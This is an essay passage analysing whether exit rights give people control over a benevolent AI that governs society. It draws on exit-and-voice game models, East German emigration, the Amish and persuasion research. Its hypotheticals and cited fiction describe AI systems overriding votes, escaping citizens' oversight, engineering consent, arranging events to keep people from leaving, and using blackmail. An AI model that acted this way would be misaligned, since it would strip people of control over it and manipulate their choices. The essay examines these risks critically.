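Pettit rejects a general right to leave as a way for people to control the state, because it would put the state "at the mercy of individual whim". Taylor answers that federations let people move freely among their towns and provinces without falling apart, and he seems to be right about movement at that level. He also cites a 2014 footnote in which Pettit grants that people who could set an arrangement aside at will would have a certain sort of control over it. Likewise, a master has little power over a slave who can leave at any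 time and has money and somewhere to go.

The argument depends mostly on people having "somewhere to go". Taylor himself says that exit loses most of its force at the national level, because emigration is too hard for most people, and he repeats Kant's warning that a world state would be a "soulless despotism". His towns also need a federal government to fund the vouchers and keep the competition fair, and he thinks citizens must control that government by voice, which lets them repair the system if it fails. If one AI governs everywhere, it takes the federal government's place. People could still escape a bullying mayor by moving to the next town, which is worth having, but they would stay within the AI's power, and only the AI could repair the system.

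Taylor may well be right that people would be free from domination where several independent rulers compete and moving is easy. But they would not be rulers in Aristotle's sense or lawmakers in Rousseau's, and Taylor accepts this trade-off. Residents of his ideal market would not need local democracy. Richard Dagger, another political theorist in the republican tradition, complains that people would then shop for cities as they shop for clothes and leave the governing to supposedly apolitical professionals. If those professionals were machines, residents might like the service even better and take even less interest in governing.

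### Three people under the same AI

Suppose the carpenter leaves with 600 other adults to found a settlement on land the AI sets aside. Her sister stays and votes in regular referenda, and the AI has carried out every result so far. Their neighbour, a retired postman, also stays, but he never votes and refuses all the AI's advice. The AI could overrule any of them, though it never has.

| | Taking turns at ruling | Making the laws together | Having no master |
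|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour, who refuses advice | No, because he never takes part | No, because he never votes | Only in matters where the AI cannot override his refusal |
| The carpenter, who secedes | Yes, inside the settlement | Yes, inside the settlement | Only if the AI cannot take the settlement back |
| The sister, who votes | Only if the voters' decisions are final | Only if voters control the agenda and the result stands | Only if voters could dismiss the AI |

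The neighbour governs only his own life. He can eat what he likes and keep his savings in a tin, but because he never votes, he has no part in deciding where the new town goes. Aristotle defines a citizen by the power to take part, so the neighbour would still be one if the referenda are binding. He would fall short of the citizen of Aristotle's best state, who is willing as well as able to govern. He might be a useful voter if he did vote. If most other voters ask the same machine what to think, the result may be close to the machine's answer, and his vote would be one of the few cast without consulting it.

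The carpenter has the fullest share in ruling, but over the smallest territory. With a council of twenty and one-year terms, each of her 600 companions could serve once every thirty years. In a city of a million adults, the same rota would take 50,000 years. The settlers decide on their own schools, taxes and building sites, but the AI still controls the river, the climate and war. Aristotle denied that trading cities became one state merely by promising not to wrong each other, partly because no common officials enforced the promise. The AI does enforce such a promise on the settlement, so in the matters it controls, the carpenter is as much a subject as before. She has also given up her vote in the society where her sister lives.

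The AI's good record does not show whether the sister governs. If it carries out the referenda only because it chooses to, she is like Nozick's slaves, whose master can cancel the vote. If she and the other voters could dismiss the AI and run the country without it, then it works for them. In that case she has a say, though only one vote among millions, in far larger decisions than the carpenter's, including those about the river and war. According to Aristotle, Solon let poorer Athenians elect their officials and call them to account, but did not let them hold office individually. The sister could find out whether she has even that much power by proposing a referendum on replacing the AI.

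## Does leaving put pressure on a ruler that needs nobody?

The carpenter's sister can test the AI by proposing a referendum on replacing it. The carpenter left instead, and it is less clear that her leaving gave the AI any reason to change how it treated the people who stayed. In Taylor's competing towns, a bullying mayor loses the taxes of everyone who moves away. An AI that grows the food and staffs the hospitals loses no taxes when 601 people leave, and it has less maintenance to do.

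Hirschman described how exit and voice affect each other, but he did not work out exactly when a threat to leave changes what a ruler does. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) tried to work this out in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* by turning his framework into a game between a citizen and a government.

### The game, move by move

The game begins after the government has taken something from the citizen, such as money or a civil right. The thing taken is worth 1 to whoever holds it. Suppose the AI has taken away the right of the carpenter's town to choose its own building sites, because it expects to choose better ones. The carpenter moves first. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing, and Clark and colleagues call this last choice loyalty.

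If she stays and says nothing, she gets 0, the baseline for the other payoffs. If she leaves, she gets E, the value to her of life elsewhere. Either way, the ruler keeps the 1 it took, but if she stays it also gets L, the value to it of a loyal citizen, who may supply taxes, votes, work or legitimacy. Complaining lowers her payoff by c, which may represent an afternoon of her time or, under a harsher government, a prison sentence.

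If she complains, the ruler either gives the right back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The table shows every way the game can end, with E at 0.3 and c at 0.2.

| What happens | The carpenter gets | The ruler gets | Ruler's payoff if L = 1.5 | Ruler's payoff if L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E = 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L | 2.5 | 1.1 |
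| She complains and the ruler gives way | 1 − c = 0.8 | L | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| She complains, the ruler ignores her and she leaves | E − c = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She complains, the ruler ignores her and she stays | −c = −0.2 | 1 + L | 2.5 | 1.1 |

To solve such a game, we start from the last move. By then, what the carpenter lost by complaining is the same whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise. The ruler can work this out in advance. If she would stay anyway, the ruler gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. The ruler therefore gives way only to someone who has somewhere worth going and whose loyalty is worth more to it than the thing it took.

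With L at 1.5, the carpenter complains, the ruler returns the right, and she ends up with 0.8. With L at 0.1, the ruler would rather keep the building sites than keep her. If she complained first, she would end up with 0.1, so she leaves at once with 0.3, and nothing changes for the people who stay. The Nigerian railway's managers were in much the same position as this ruler, because the treasury covered their losses. Nozick's communities bid for Cleo only because her work adds 12 sacks to the harvest.

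The burden of complaining, c, affects whether the carpenter complains, but not how the ruler responds. An AI could reduce c almost to zero by asking all its subjects every morning what they think, but in this game that would give it no more reason to act on the answers.

A ruler can also need some people and not others. Clark and colleagues give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments preyed on the general population but listened to industries that relied on sophisticated technology and skilled people. In *Excession*, the Minds want Genar-Hofoen's help with an errand, and he gets a new body in return. Most Culture citizens have nothing the Minds want, so if these citizens get their way, it must be for some other reason.

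### What silence shows

Clark and colleagues then add a first move in which the government decides whether to take anything from the citizen. A government that needs a citizen who could leave takes nothing from her, because it would have to return what it took or lose her, so she never has to complain. They illustrate this with the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 per cent of the country's stock market, whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

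This makes power hard to observe. A quiet citizen may be so important that the government never acts against her, or so trapped that complaining is pointless. Clark and colleagues warn that a government with few protesters may still need its people badly and ignore them only because they cannot leave.

The AI's good record in the carpenter's country is just as hard to interpret. It may have respected every referendum because it still needs electricians, or because it approves of referenda. Nobody can tell which while it needs electricians, but once machines do the wiring, its approval will be the only reason left to respect a referendum.

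A citizen who is unsure how much the ruler needs her may complain and get nowhere. With E at 0.3 and c at 0.2, the carpenter gets 0.3 if she leaves at once, 0.8 if she complains and it works, and 0.1 if she complains and it does not. Complaining is therefore the better choice if she thinks there is more than about a 29 per cent chance that the AI needs her. People who had always lived under human governments might well overestimate that chance and go on petitioning an AI that no longer needed anyone.

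### A ruler that cares

The government in this game cares only about what it can keep. A benevolent AI also wants the carpenter's life to go well. Clark and colleagues do not consider such a ruler, so the extension that follows is not one of their results.

Suppose the ruler adds the carpenter's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to its own. If w is 0, the ruler does not care about her. If w is 1, it values a gain to her as much as an equal gain to its other purposes, which for a benevolent AI would include the good it expects its building sites to do for everyone else.

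If she can leave, the ruler gets L + w(1 − c) by giving way and 1 + w(E − c) by ignoring her. The c terms cancel, so if E is below 1, the ruler gives way when w is greater than (1 − L)/(1 − E). With L at 0.1 and E at 0.3, this threshold is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If she cannot leave, the ruler gets L + w(1 − c) by giving way and 1 + L − wc by ignoring her, because she stays. It then gives way when w is greater than 1.

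A ruler with a weight of 1.1 would therefore return the right to a trapped carpenter but refuse it to one who could leave. The trapped carpenter would end up with 0.8, and the free one would leave with 0.3. Similarly, parents may relax the house rules for a grown son who has nowhere else to live, but they are more likely to suggest he move out if he can afford a decent flat.

If she can leave, the ruler stands to lose L, which is a reason to give way. But she also has less to lose if it refuses, which makes refusing easier for a ruler that cares about her. In this version of the game, being able to leave weakens her case whenever E is greater than L. For a ruler that needs nobody, L is close to 0, so almost any tolerable life elsewhere weakens her case.

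Helping people leave makes the effect stronger. Suppose the AI pays for the carpenter's journey and builds her a house, which raises the value of her life elsewhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The weight it would need to place on her welfare before changing how it governs rises from 1.29 to 3. She is better off than if it had let her go with nothing, but the AI is less likely to change.

This result depends on several simplifications. The AI may be fond of the carpenter and want her around, which would raise L without her doing anything useful. But a ruler that wants people to stay for its own sake has a reason to make leaving harder. The extension also covers only one citizen. If the whole town lost its right to choose building sites, her departure would settle her complaint but not her neighbours'. If those who minded most left with her, though, the remaining complaints might not weigh much. And an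 AI might think it wrong to take the decision away from the town, however good its choices were. Such an AI would give way whether or not she could leave.

### Departures as information

Clark and colleagues assume that the government harmed the citizen deliberately. Hirschman had in mind an accidental decline that the managers would fix if they knew about it. That seems to describe a benevolent ruler's mistakes better. If the AI has put a clinic in the wrong place and families start moving away, it can find out why and move the clinic.

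Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, observes that leaders who share their members' interests could simply ask them how well they are being led, as Ed Koch did when he was mayor of New York. Hirschman made a similar point in his 1970 book. The economist Milton Friedman had written that parents could express their views about schools directly by moving their children to another school, and Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might naively suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them!"

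But when a powerful ruler asks people for their views, they may give the answer it seems to want, as Underhill does when he tells the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. Leaving is harder to fake, because it means giving up a home and a garden. An AI that wanted honest criticism might learn more from a few departures than from many polite replies, especially if it waited until people were out of its reach to ask why they had left.

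Departures can also mislead a ruler that watches only those who remain. If 90 people in a village of 100 rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and the other 10, who want more of a say, rate theirs at 2, the average is 7.4. If those 10 leave, the average rises to 8, although nobody's life in the village has improved. An AI that aimed to maximize the average happiness of its current residents would treat the departures as progress, so a well-designed one would have to keep counting people after they left.

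Even if the AI had perfect information, that would not help the carpenter much. She has told it that she wants a part in choosing the building sites. It understands her, but it thinks the town is better off if it chooses them itself. If she leaves, it may learn how strongly she feels, but a lack of information did not cause their dispute.

### Taxpayers and oil

Human governments provide evidence about what happens when a ruler stops needing its people's cooperation. Clark and colleagues retell an argument by the political scientists Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien about seventeenth-century England, where wealth was shifting from landowners to wool producers, merchants and financiers. The Crown could count fields, but wealth that people could move or hide was harder to count and tax. Monarchs who needed money for wars had to take more notice of the people who had it.

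Oil can have the opposite effect. A government that sells oil needs to collect less tax, so it has less reason to accept limits on its power in exchange for revenue. Political scientists call the association between such income and authoritarian rule the political resource curse. Clark and colleagues argue that the amount of oil matters less than the share of government income that comes from it. The government of a rich country with large oilfields may still depend mainly on taxes, and therefore on its taxpayers' cooperation.

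An AI that produces everything it needs is like an oil state that does not need taxpayers, soldiers or even foreign buyers for its oil. A government with its own income, whether kind or cruel, does not have to ask its people for anything, which leaves them with less to bargain with. The comparison is only partial, because some explanations of the resource curse emphasise that rulers spend oil money on buying off or repressing their opponents, and a benevolent AI would presumably do neither.

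The order of events also seems to matter. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a model with the same two conditions, that the ruler depends on its supporters and that they can credibly withdraw. He argues that firm limits on the ruler tend to survive if they are in place before resource money becomes important, but that otherwise the money removes the ruler's reason to accept any. Clark and colleagues note that Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States were established democracies before resource income arrived, which fits the argument, though four successful countries cannot prove it.

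Wiens concludes that it is futile to advise a ruler who already lives on oil revenue to submit to public oversight. If the same holds for machines, people would have to secure a say in how they are governed while the machine still needed them. Clark and colleagues give a reason a ruler might agree at that stage. Citizens who expect the ruler to need them less in future will not trust its promises and may withhold their cooperation now, so the ruler may accept binding limits to keep them working.

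In the stories where people cannot leave, they do not have leverage over the AI at any point. The humanoids need nothing from anyone in Two Rivers when they open their shop, and Prime Intellect locks Lawrence out of its controls before most people know that anything has changed.

### East Germany before 1989

East Germany is the best-documented case of a government that needed its people and had to decide whether to let them leave. Even after it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it allowed an average of about 25,000 people a year to emigrate between 1962 and 1988. In *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) studied a random sample of more than 500 application files to find out who these emigrants were.

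Pensioners and applicants who had actively opposed the government were more likely to get permission, while professionals were less likely. The state was willing to lose people who caused it trouble or whose work it did not need, and it tried to keep the others. It also punished many applicants with surveillance or prison, which Michel and colleagues interpret as a way to ensure that only the most determined opponents went through with it.

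The ruler in the game cannot change E, but a real ruler can, which complicates the game's lesson. A ruler that depends on its people can respond to the threat of departure by giving them what they want or by building a wall. East Germany's leaders relied on the Berlin Wall for 28 years, and the doctors and engineers they needed most had the worst chance of leaving. An AI that needs nobody has no such motive to lock people in.

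Getting rid of opponents did not work for long. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) compares crime before and after a reform of late 1983, after which an additional 65,200 people left, in counties that lost many people and counties that lost few. Where more people left, crime fell at first, but several years later political crimes connected with the border, such as illegal crossing attempts, rose sharply.

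Petitions to the government suggest that this happened because the departures had made more people want to go. Those who left could help friends and relatives follow them, and their neighbours had learned that defying the state was a way to get a permit. Officials complained in an internal report that "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants". So the departures removed critics but also produced new ones, which one would not expect from Hirschman's account of departures weakening protest.

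### Why exit and protest rose together

In 1989 East Germans left and protested at the same time. Hungary began opening its border with Austria in May, and tens of thousands of East Germans eventually escaped that way. In Leipzig, crowds marched every Monday from late September, and more than 300,000 people joined on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later. In December the government began negotiating with the opposition, and they soon agreed on free elections. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, found a more complex relationship between leaving and protest than most earlier studies had.

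Gehlbach's model shows why this is puzzling. Citizens and leaders divide something worth 1, and if the citizens leave, each side gets a smaller fixed amount. Before bargaining, citizens can give something up to organise. If they do, the two sides split equally what they gain from the citizens staying. If they don't, the leaders offer them just enough to make them stay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that both sides would get 0.2 if the citizens left. Citizens receive 0.2 if they are unorganised and 0.5 if they are organised. If organising uses up 0.25, it is worth doing, because it gains them 0.3. Now suppose life abroad improves, so that citizens would get 0.4 by leaving. They now receive 0.4 if unorganised and 0.6 if organised. The gain from organising has fallen to 0.2, so they no longer organise. A better exit makes an existing organisation more effective, but it also makes people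 less likely to organise. In this example, the citizens are still better off than before, since they get 0.4 without an organisation and previously had 0.25 left after organising.

In the model, few citizens would think it worthwhile to organise if their leaders hardly needed them. If citizens would still get 0.2 by leaving, but the leaders would keep 0.7 without them, organising would raise the citizens' share only from 0.2 to 0.25. Gehlbach gives an example from Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly accepted long delays in their pay. The delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local job market and had little to fear if workers quit. People who live under a powerful AI might stay silent for the same reason, and an observer could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

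The model implies that East Germans should have been less inclined to organise once leaving became easier in 1989, unless something else changed. Gehlbach suggests several other changes. Earlier that year the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary, so protest looked less dangerous. New East German leaders seemed to mind the exodus more than their predecessors had. Seeing so many people leave may also have persuaded others that the state was weak and that their neighbours were as unhappy as they were.

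Clark and colleagues put more weight on exit itself. They argue that once East Germans could leave, their protests carried a threat, and that the government's surrender showed it had depended on its people all along. This may be part of the explanation, but Poland's communists had given up power that summer without a comparable exodus. The loss of Soviet protection might have been enough to bring down the East German government too, though perhaps more slowly.

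Gehlbach also reports a 2003 study by the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, which compared emigration and protest across East German counties and towns. Places with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which they had less. One explanation is that a few departures show people that others are unhappy, but after a great many, too few people remain to organise a march. The pattern is a correlation from one collapsing state, but it suggests that both of Hirschman's accounts can be true at different stages.

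Some of this could happen under an AI. If the carpenter's departure makes her neighbours realise how many of them want a say, they may start to organise, whether or not the AI needs them. But East Germany's government needed the protesters to keep the economy running, and it had just learned that the Soviet Union would not save it. The AI's subjects could all protest without depriving it of anything it needs, so they would have to rely on it caring about their demands.

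### When there is no way out

Some political scientists doubt that voice depends on the threat of exit. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), objects that Clark and colleagues, like Gehlbach, leave out the hardest part of politics, getting people to act together. He argues that people organise most readily when they cannot escape individually.

Schoppa takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, who imagines a dictator wondering whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Everyone needs water and nobody can switch to something cheaper, so a rise that steep might turn grumbling into a revolt. Schoppa adds that people join protests because friends and neighbours ask them to, and that these social ties grow where people stay for years.

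Schoppa concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for most people to use as a threat, but easy enough for some that the rest do not organise. A town where only the richest tenth can afford private schools may be in this position. He therefore thinks that giving people a little more choice can leave them with less influence.

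Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, reaches a similar conclusion about unions of states with a different argument. Members of a union keep one another to the rules partly by retaliating against cheats, which also hurts those who retaliate. A member with a fairly good alternative may leave rather than retaliate, so the union can threaten only mild punishments, and everyone cheats more. In Bednar's model, having an exit option makes a member better off only if the option is better than belonging to a thriving union. If the AI enforced the rules among its settlements, this problem would mostly disappear, because no settlement would have to punish another.

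Schoppa's argument helps those who think that having a say is enough, because it suggests that people could have an effective voice without an easy way out. But it assumes that governments have reasons to listen. People who act together can threaten to vote a government out or rebel against it. Neither threat would work on an AI that could ignore the vote and had no soldiers to desert it. Otherwise, Schoppa thinks, protest works by giving rulers information they lack. He cites a study of farming societies in which rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax the land could bear. An AI with a sensor in every field would not need a council for that.

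He also stresses that rulers and subjects often share some interests, so voice can show a government what it would gain by listening. This is the most promising channel for people under a benevolent AI, because it by definition wants what is good for them. It might learn from an angry town meeting that people value choosing their building sites more than it had estimated, even if those sites sometimes flood. In the extended game, a ruler that cares enough gives way to people who cannot leave, and may do so sooner than for people who can.

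Preventing people from leaving encourages them to speak up only if they can do so safely, and Underhill, who has nowhere to go, learns to keep quiet. If the carpenter had been unable to leave, she might have organised the whole town, and her sister would have had a stronger ally at the next referendum, but the AI would still have decided whether to honour the result.

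## Can people cared for by a far superior mind really choose to leave?

Leaving frees the carpenter from the AI's rule, even if it puts no pressure on the AI, but only if she is able to go. The captain's weekly offer of the fare home, which answered Hume's objection, means little if the passenger needs daily treatment from the ship's doctor, or has lived on board since birth and knows nothing about the town. It also means little if the captain can talk anyone out of going, or never lets anyone back on board.

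### Living without the machine

Suppose the AI has put a device in the carpenter's chest to keep her heartbeat regular, and adjusts it every night. She may leave whenever she likes, but she will die within a month if the AI stops adjusting it. The AI gave her the device because she was ill and never meant to hold her.

A rich and kind ruler could remove this obstacle fairly easily by giving her a device that works on its own or training a doctor to go with her. The Culture lets emigrants take almost nothing, to protect the people they settle among, but that reason would not apply to 601 adults on empty land.

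A society cannot easily hand skills to people who want to leave. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. As people leave more to it, they lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for one another through lack of practice. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who cannot, but with the AI as guardian of all humanity. People can then either submit to the AI's decisions or make worse ones themselves.

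If Krook is right, a right to leave can lose its value while the law stays the same. A group of settlers leaving in the first year of the AI's rule would include people who had run a waterworks or delivered babies, but sixty years later hardly anyone alive would have done either.

Krook does not measure how quickly people would lose these skills, and many readers will reject his premise that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. People can also relearn skills, and an AI could teach the settlers to deliver babies before they left. But they would have to spend years practising work that a machine already did better and that they would need to do only if they left. Few people would bother unless they belonged to a community that valued the work for its own sake.

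### Growing up inside

The Amish, a Christian group with roots among the Swiss Anabaptists of the sixteenth century, reject higher education, car ownership and the internet while living among Americans who accept all three. According to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, 85 per cent or more of their young people typically join the church, and the number of congregations rose from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025.

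Nobody is born a member of the Amish church. At sixteen, Amish teenagers enter a period called rumspringa, or "running around", in which the church's rules do not bind them. Mazie (2005) explains in *Consenting Adults?* that they have a year or more to try cars, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to be baptized. Those who join must consent expressly, which most countries do not require of people born there.

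People may stay in a sheltered community even when they know something of life outside it. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 directory to trace 3,768 adult children of Amish families in one Ohio settlement. About 30 per cent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, compared with about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Meanwhile, many men had moved from farms to factories and building crews, so young people were seeing more of the outside world when they decided whether to stay. The directory does not record anyone's reasons, but ignorance alone would not explain why fewer people left as they saw more.

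What people lose by leaving may explain part of it. Greksa and Korbin write that people who decline to join the church give up the life they grew up with and much of their contact with family and neighbours. Those who join and later leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cuts them off completely. A nineteen-year-old may accept baptism because she loves the Amish way of life or because she doesn't want to lose contact with her mother.

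According to a blog post on Econlib (2010), Amish women are just as free as other American women because nobody uses threats of violence to keep them. On this view, an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy "knows what she's getting into", and her consent is meaningful despite her upbringing. The post ends with the question of whether it would matter if 90 per cent of people were Amish.

*Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) makes the right to leave depend on the society a person enters as well as the group she leaves. An Amish woman who leaves today enters a huge society with jobs, colleges and plenty of possible friends. In the other direction, the demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 outsiders who joined the Amish over some seventy or eighty years. In the carpenter's country, almost everybody lives under the AI, and the society outside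 is a few hundred people in a valley.

### The children's schooling

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far a state may go in preparing children to leave their community. Wisconsin had fined three Amish fathers for keeping children of fourteen and fifteen out of high school, which the law required until sixteen. The state argued that some of these children would leave the Amish and be badly equipped for life outside. The majority called this highly speculative and sided with the fathers. It saw no evidence that young people with practical training and a habit of hard work would become a burden on anyone.

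In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice White agreed that Amish parents could keep their children out of high school, but he thought the case was close. Some Amish children, he wrote, might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and a state may try to give them "an option other than the life they have led in the past". The majority had asked only whether a person who left could support herself. A benevolent AI could meet that test by giving everyone who left a house and money. White's standard is more demanding because it considers what kinds of life a person has the training to lead.

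Justice Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Only Frieda Yoder, aged fifteen, had testified, saying that her own religious beliefs were behind her decision to stop school. Douglas noted that Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children, so asking them all would not have been difficult.

The carpenter's settlement would face the same dispute within a few years, since children born there never chose to secede. If the AI makes them attend its schools until they are sixteen, many will probably leave to live under its care, and the settlement may not outlast its founders. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. If the AI leaves the children alone, they may grow up unable to live anywhere else. It could ask each child,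 as Douglas wanted, but unlike a judge, it might know in advance how each way of asking would affect the answer.

### Who is able to go

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that a right to leave is least useful to the people who most need to escape. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she considered women in cultural and religious minorities that treat them as inferior. Girls in these groups often get less schooling than boys, and they may marry young, sometimes without much choice. If they later divorce, they risk losing their children. Many also learn from childhood to see themselves as fit only for a subordinate role, so leaving may hardly occur to them.

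Okin drew on Hirschman to argue that people who plainly cannot leave a group have less influence over its rules. She also thought it unfair to tell a woman who could leave that she must either put up with unequal treatment or lose her family and her faith. Kukathas thinks outsiders have no right to reform a group whose members are free to leave, even if they would lose a great deal by leaving.

The Amish figures do not settle this disagreement. In the Ohio settlement, 8.5 per cent of men and 8.0 per cent of women had left, while in an Indiana settlement men were about twice as likely to leave as women. Even equal rates would not show that leaving was equally easy for men and women, because a directory does not record who wanted to leave but could not.

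A benevolent AI would presumably not keep girls out of school or treat half its people as inferior, but Okin's point could still apply in a milder form. Someone who asks the AI what to eat, whom to marry and how to answer her sister's letters has more reason than most people to spend time away from it, but would also find that harder. The carpenter, who still trusts her own judgement, could probably manage it.

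### A better persuader

Gurgeh, in *The Player of Games*, is well educated, famous and free to refuse what the Culture asks of him. Special Circumstances wants him to spend about five years away from home so that he can compete in the enormous game that decides who becomes emperor of Azad. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone apparently rejected by Special Circumstances, tempts him to cheat in a match for the sake of a perfect win. It records him cheating and threatens to expose him unless he gets its old job back for it, so he accepts the mission on condition that Special Circumstances takes the drone back. Banks reveals at the end that the drone was working for Special Circumstances all along and went with Gurgeh to Azad in disguise.

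If Gurgeh had refused, he would have lost his reputation but not his liberty or his home. He weighed his options sensibly, but the machines had arranged them. An AI that wanted to keep the carpenter could also do so without threatening her. A week before she is due to leave, it could arrange for the town to ask her to build the roof of its new concert hall, the best job of her life. She would have a good reason to stay, but she would probably feel differently about it if she learned why the offer had come that week.

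In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by a writer who calls himself Iceman, an AI offers to upload people's minds permanently into an online game but needs their consent. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions the game, which is based on *My Little Pony*, and the studio's head, Hanna, builds an AI version of the pony princess Celestia to run it. Celest-A.I.'s only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and the story presents this as completely consensual.

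Consent is the main obstacle to Celest-A.I.'s goal, so she becomes extremely good at getting it. TV Tropes notes that she understands human psychology so well, and has so much influence in the outside world, that she could arrange events to make almost anyone agree, however reluctant at first. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *MLP*, readers split fairly evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. The split isn't surprising, since the people inside have what they value and all of them consented. A ruler that wanted to stop people from leaving would have an easier job than Celest-A.I., because people who do nothing stay where they are.

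*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive real AI systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

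| Who did the persuading | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

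In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had been coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

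This makes it difficult to say when persuasion undermines a choice. If the AI tells the carpenter 37 true things about winters in the valley (roughly the number of claims an AI made per conversation), it has informed her, and she may decide more wisely. If ten of them are false, it has manipulated her. She would probably feel equally well informed either way, so whether she chooses freely depends on the AI's honesty.

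The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers checked after about four and a half months.

These results fall well short of Celest-A.I.'s powers. A 13-point shift on a policy question is large for political persuasion, but a person deciding whether to leave her country cares more about the question and has thought about it longer. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. But a person living under a benevolent AI might have known and trusted it since childhood.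 The AI could also talk to her again whenever its influence wore off, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

### No way back

If the AI talks the carpenter out of leaving and its influence then fades, she can apply again next year. Someone whom Celest-A.I. talks into uploading cannot reverse the decision, so even a week of influence could have a permanent result. A compulsory wait after the AI last discusses the choice with someone would therefore help most when the choice is irreversible.

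Being unable to return can also keep people from trying a life they might have liked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the carpenter thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of loving the settlement, a gain of 10 compared with staying, and a 60 per cent chance of hating it, a loss of 8. If she can never return, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8, or −0.8, so she stays. If she can come back after a year, having lost only 1, it is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4, so she goes. A ruler who lets everyone leave can therefore still keep many people by refusing to readmit anyone.

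An irreversible choice can still be free. People freely decide to have children, though they cannot undo the decision. But most of them have seen other people's children, while nobody considering uploading could have met someone who had tried it and come back. The Amish make membership a lifelong commitment, but they let young people look around for a year or more first. Members may also move to another Amish settlement with stricter or looser rules and return when they like.

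### What standard could an AI-run society meet?

Someone who thinks the right to leave is enough can reply that upbringing shapes everyone's choices. Amish parents bring up a daughter to want a buggy and a large family, just as their neighbours bring up theirs to want a car and a degree. The majority in *Yoder* observed that two more years of compulsory school would largely influence, and might determine, a child's religious future. If upbringing invalidates consent, then hardly anyone has ever consented to a marriage, a job or a faith.

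This is a good reply to anyone who demands a choice that nothing has shaped. It works less well for an AI. Human parents are not very good at getting the adults they want, and in the Ohio settlement 22 per cent of families with grown children had at least one child who was no longer Amish. But an AI that had raised millions of children might predict quite accurately which lessons would produce adults who stayed. A teacher who cannot foresee a lesson's effect leaves the outcome to the child and to chance, while an AI that can foresee it settles the outcome whichever lesson it picks, even if it would rather not. The AI could leave most of the teaching to people who disagree with one another, though some of the lessons would be worse.

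Some writers on religious minorities have looked for a lower standard than full independence of mind. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools should make sure students can reasonably leave a community when belonging becomes too painful, without trying to teach them to choose all their beliefs rationally. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* would keep a narrow right to leave that protects basic human rights, and add routes into the wider society that serve adults more than children. A forty-year-old who has never cooked without the AI's help might gain more from a course and a room in the settlement than she would have from a different childhood.

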